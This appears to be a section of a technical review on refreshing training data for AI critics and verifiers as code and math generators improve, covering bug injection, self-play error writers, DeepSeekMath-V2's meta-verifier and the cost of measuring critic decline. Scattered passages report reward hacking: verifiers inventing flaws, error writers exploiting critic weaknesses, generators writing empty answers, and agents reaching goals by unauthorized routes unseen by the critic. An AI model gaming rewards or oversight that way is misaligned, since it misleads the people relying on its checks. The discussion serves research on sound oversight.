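| Source of bugs | Claude Sonnet 4's repair rate | GPT-5's repair rate | GPT-4o's repair rate | Files changed per bug | Trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
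| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5 | 68.7 | 32.8 | 2.6 | 50.7 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9 | 77.5 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 50.5 |
| BugInstruct | 54.6 | 67.8 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 49.9 |
| FeatAdd | 41.4 | 53.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 51.9 |

The accidental bugs from FeatAdd were the hardest for the two stronger models, but GPT-4o had more trouble with the deliberate ones. The evidence that accidental bugs are better training material is weaker. The trained model scored 49.9% without the extra FeatAdd repairs and two points higher with them, a difference of about ten of the benchmark's 500 problems. A 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way dropped from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on the same bugs raised it to 42.2%.

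When a language model sorted the bugs by type, FeatAdd's mix was close to that of real software bugs. BugInstruct mostly produced errors in tracking a program's state or sharing data between its parts. Its instructions to the agent had suggested such bugs, for example two objects that share one list. A newer model given the same instructions would probably produce a similar mix, so a developer who upgrades the model that writes the bugs may also need to revise the prompt.

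The changes that introduced FeatAdd's bugs averaged 4,376 tokens, compared with 394 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Sonwane and colleagues warn that the method may become less effective once strong models stop introducing bugs when they add features. They suggest having the model in training generate the bugs instead.

Developers can have a model plant errors deliberately instead of waiting for it to make them by accident, but the model often chooses the easiest edit. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. When they simply asked for bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes. They got more useful bugs by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes while keeping the program runnable.

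Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in mathematics. When a model planted errors in correct solutions, most were basic arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. After training on these errors, a critic corrected 49.0% of the solutions in a set of tests, down from 53.0% before training. A critic trained on natural wrong answers corrected about 55%.

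Developers can also train a model to imitate real bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses past bug fixes to train a model to turn the fixed code back into the faulty code. In one version, one model describes the change in words and a second makes it. The second model's instructions don't mention that the change will cause a bug, so that it doesn't default to the kind of bug it would produce on its own.

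*WitnessGym* (2026) injects bugs into real projects and reports that, in blinded comparisons, they were hard to distinguish from historical bugs. Such methods can supply many new examples in current code. But the injected bugs are based on human programmers' past mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes a current model makes.

Wei and colleagues also found that a model that kept planting and repairing new bugs did better than one that only repaired bugs from earlier rounds. This supports continuing to renew the data, but the first model also practiced planting bugs, which may account for some of its lead.

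Both BugPilot and Wei and colleagues' system use failing tests to confirm that a bug is real. Labeling therefore takes little work, but the data excludes bugs that the existing tests can't expose.

### An error writer and a critic that train against each other

In the methods above, the error writer doesn't respond to what the critic has learned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic, trained the two against each other. They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B and gave both some initial training on PRM800K, a set of mathematical solution steps that people had labeled right or wrong. Each game then works as follows:

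1. A language model solves a problem, and the researchers pick one of its correct steps.
2. The error writer chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver continues several times from each version. The rewritten step counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewritten version.
4. The critic judges the step. If it catches the error, it gains a point and the writer loses one. If it misses the error, the points go the other way.
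5. Both models train on the results. The critic's training data also includes correct steps, so it can't win by flagging everything.

The researchers ran two rounds. The results on three sets of human-labeled steps were as follows, in percent:

| Test set | Measure | Before the games | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench | Accuracy | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
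| PRM800K | Balanced accuracy | 71.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| PRM800K | Wrong steps caught | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| PRM800K | Correct steps accepted | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| DeltaBench | Balanced accuracy | 54.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| DeltaBench | Wrong steps caught | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |
| DeltaBench | Correct steps accepted | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |

Of the three, DeltaBench comes closest to testing the critic on a newer kind of generator. Its steps come from reasoning models that write long solutions, while the critic trained on short ones. The critic's balanced accuracy rose by more than five points, entirely because it raised fewer false alarms, but it caught fewer of the errors than before. A developer that wants to recover a lost detection rate should therefore check that rate separately, because balanced accuracy is an average and can rise even when the detection rate falls.

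The error writer and the critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the new writer fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from their games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead matched the new writer against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then trained the original critic on the data from both rounds, and its final accuracy was 77.7%. This resembles retraining from scratch, which worked better than continual training for Singh and colleagues' judges.

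One reason Chen and colleagues give for their method is that language models are replaced quickly, so labels on one model's outputs may not suit the next. Their system can take its correct steps from any current model without new human labels, but it must run the solver many times for each planted error. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar contest to train a process reward model.

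The five types of error stay fixed unless someone revises them, and the model that writes the errors first learned to make them from old human-labeled data. The solver test, like the usual labels for process reward models, accepts steps that skip a justification but still lead to the right answer. Training rewards the critic for a correct verdict, whether or not its explanation is true.

### Natural failures of the current generator

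DeepSeek collects errors that its models make on their own instead of inserting errors deliberately. DeepSeekMath-V2 has a generator that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that checks them. As the generator improves, DeepSeek retrains the verifier on the generator's new proofs.

For the first version, the researchers gathered 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of the proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors or omissions (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). The verifier learned to list the flaws in each proof and predict its grade. It earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's grade.

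Under this reward, a verifier that graded a flawed proof correctly would get full marks even if it had invented the flaws it listed. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the grade. When they added the meta-verifier's score to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its grades were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself supplied the quality scores, so they aren't an independent measurement.

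As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier might not catch in a single attempt. DeepSeek labeled the new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof many times.
2. Several runs of the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof gets that grade.
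4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof counts as correct.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Developers can get better labels from a weak verifier by running it many times. If the verifier detects a certain gap in only one attempt in ten, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. The developer can then train the verifier to detect such gaps in a single attempt.

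Labeling proofs automatically replaces human work with computation. In a hypothetical case where a model writes 32 analyses of a proof, 16 of them report a problem, and each of those reports is checked eight times, labeling the proof takes 160 model runs. Shao and colleagues used this process in place of all human labeling in their last two rounds of training. They say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give a figure.

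Repeated checks don't catch an error that the verifier always misses. The process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs. This risk is greater because the generator and verifier share much of their training. Each generator starts from the latest verifier, and from the second round on, each verifier starts from a model that can both generate and verify proofs. Having experts regularly label a sample of proofs, including some that every analysis accepted, would show whether verifiers were missing more of these errors over time.

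Experts who graded the finished system's best proofs found that it had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier helped select those proofs, so it must have been useful. But the researchers don't report its accuracy after each round or compare it with one they didn't retrain, so we can't tell how much the retraining contributed.

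In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) update a critic continuously while an agent trains on tasks such as online shopping and searching for information. The agent attempts a task, the critic writes several diagnoses of the attempt, and the agent tries again with each one. A diagnosis earns a reward if the new attempt scores higher than the first. The agent and the critic then both learn from the results.

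Training with a critic that was kept current raised a small Qwen3 agent's average score across four sets of tasks from 70.6 to 77.9, compared with the same reinforcement learning without a critic. A larger Qwen2.5 agent improved from 74.1 to 79.0. These gains reflect both having a critic and keeping it current. Li and colleagues report that when they froze the critic, its comments became clearly less useful as the agent improved.

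This method doesn't require anyone to label errors, so new types of error enter the data as soon as the agent starts making them. But an error has to lower the agent's score for the critic to learn from it. If an agent reaches the goal by an unauthorized route and gets full marks, the critic earns no reward for objecting. A false diagnosis can also help the agent, for example by prompting it to be more careful.

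At OpenAI, the code reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A new version of Codex can therefore update both, though they may share blind spots. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive. These reactions could provide a steady supply of labels for the reviewer's comments on current code, but not for the bugs it missed.

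### Critics that make their own training data

Tang, Li and colleagues' system, SCRIT, renews the critiques and not necessarily the errors. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-72B, writes its own examples of good criticism:

1. Seven other models solve a large set of math problems with known answers. The researchers keep the problems that have at least one right and one wrong solution.
2. Qwen studies a correct solution, then critiques another solution to the same problem step by step and writes a correction.
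3. Qwen checks the correction without help and discards the critique if the correction looks wrong.
4. The researchers train Qwen on the remaining critiques without showing it the reference solutions, so it has to learn to criticize without them.

The reference solution matters because without it, Qwen tended to approve wrong solutions. Of 665,000 solutions, 342,000 yielded a critique that passed the check, and the researchers used 170,000 of these for training. Qwen's average F1 score rose from 37.8% to 45.0% on two tests that require the critic to find the first wrong step and correct the solution. When Qwen criticized its own solutions, the share with a correct final version rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

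SCRIT needs no human critiques or stronger teacher, but it needs reliable answers. It also keeps a larger share of critiques on easy problems. About 92% of the critiques on school math problems passed the check, compared with 27% on olympiad problems. SCRIT therefore collects the fewest examples from the hard problems where better generators' errors are concentrated.

The researchers repeated the last three steps over three rounds, and the critic kept improving. They ran the first step only once, so each round produced new critiques of the same solutions. To keep the data current for a new generator, a developer would also have to collect that generator's solutions.

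One experiment suggests that renewing the data might make little difference. The researchers trained each critic on 10,000 examples of one model's solutions. The critics' F1 scores ranged only from 39.2% to 40.9%, compared with 40.2% for a mixture of all seven models' solutions. Two successive versions of a small Qwen math model both gave 40.9%. But the tests didn't separate solutions from older and newer models, so the researchers could have missed a mismatch between the training data and newer errors. Singh and colleagues did find a benefit from newer data when they tested for it directly.

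### How automated data can drift

A model trained to write errors learns to produce whatever its reward favors, so its errors may become less like those generators make. If every valid bug earns the same reward, the model will tend to write bugs that are easy to write. If it is rewarded for fooling the critic, it may learn to exploit a weakness of that critic. It can also earn that reward by writing a correct step, which the critic will rightly accept.

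Chen and colleagues' solver test prevents this last kind of cheating. When they left the error writer's failed attempts to derail the solver out of its training data, only 12.1% of its rewritten steps met the test for a real error, compared with 21.5% before any games. Those errors also fooled the critic less often.

Wei and colleagues prevent both trivial and impossible bugs through the reward. If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, a valid bug earns:

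reward = 1 − 1.8*s*, when *s* is between 0 and 1

The reward is 0.82 for a bug that one attempt in ten repairs and 0.10 for a bug that half of the attempts repair. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is −0.8. This keeps the bugs at a useful difficulty as the model improves, but a difficult bug isn't necessarily realistic. It can be hard to repair because it breaks the program in a way that no programmer or model would.

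Building bugs from a model's recent failures ties the bugs more closely to its real mistakes. When Wei and colleagues' model fails to repair a planted bug, they use the resulting code as a new bug, which contains the original bug and whatever the model got wrong while trying to fix it. *SWE-growth* (2026) similarly builds each round's new bugs from tasks that the model failed in the previous round. A frozen teacher model attempts the same repairs, which can show whether a bug that the student model failed to fix is fixable at all.

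Training a generator and verifier together can also make the generator worse. *V₁* (2026), which trains one model in both roles, warns that if the verifier is trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator may start writing empty or obviously wrong answers. These are easy to reject, so the verifier earns a high reward while learning nothing useful. The verifier can also take a shortcut by giving every solution a middling score. The researchers prevented this by rewarding only scores close to "right" or "wrong".

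Li and colleagues design their reward to direct the critic toward small flaws. The critic receives about 12 times as much reward for raising a nearly perfect attempt's score from 0.90 to 0.95 as for raising a poor one's from 0.10 to 0.15. Without this difference, it could earn just as much by pointing out obvious mistakes in poor attempts.

To check whether automated data has gone out of date, a developer can compare its planted errors with a sample of the current generator's natural errors. Similar types and sizes are a good sign, but Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed that even a close imitation may train a model poorly. Measuring how many natural errors the critic catches is a better test.

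### The cost of checking whether a refresh is needed

Measuring a small fall in detection rate takes many natural errors. Suppose that a critic caught 70% of an older generator's errors and a developer wants to know whether this has fallen to 65% on a newer one. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of errors needed from each generator is approximately:

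*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall of 2.5 points would take about four times as many errors.

Finding 1,370 errors requires checking about 4,600 outputs if the generator is wrong 30% of the time, and 27,400 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Checking 27,400 outputs would take nearly 23,000 hours at the fifty minutes per answer that CriticGPT's contractors typically needed. Checking outputs can cost more than planting a new set of errors, and the cost rises as the generator improves.

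Developers can compare old and new training data with less work by testing two critics on the same errors. They train one critic on old data and one on new data, then give both the same natural errors from the newer generator. Only errors that one critic catches and the other misses help show which is better, so differences in how hard the errors are largely cancel out.

Suppose that both critics catch 60% of the errors and both miss 25%. The refreshed critic alone catches another 10% and the old critic alone catches 5%, so their detection rates are 70% and 65%. They disagree on only 15% of the errors, and the developer needs about 470 errors in total to detect the difference. If the critics' misses were unrelated, they would disagree on 44% of the errors and the test would need about 1,380:

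| Comparison | Natural errors needed | Outputs at a 30% error rate | Outputs at a 5% error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One critic on two generators | 1,370 from each | 4,600 | 27,400 |
| Two critics on the same errors, disagreeing on 15% | 470 | 1,600 | 9,400 |
| Two critics on the same errors, disagreeing on 44% | 1,380 | 4,600 | 27,600 |

The paired test also measures aging itself, which a fall in one critic's detection rate can't do. But the developer has to train the second critic first. The developer could limit the expense by using a small pilot set of new data, but would then also have to train the first critic on an equally small set of old data.

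Automatic labels reduce the cost much further where tests or answer keys are reliable. Elsewhere, developers can save time by having people review only the outputs that a checker flags, but this leaves out the errors that the checker missed. If current critics miss the same errors, the measured detection rates for both the checker and the critics will be too high, and the test may omit the errors that new training data should cover.
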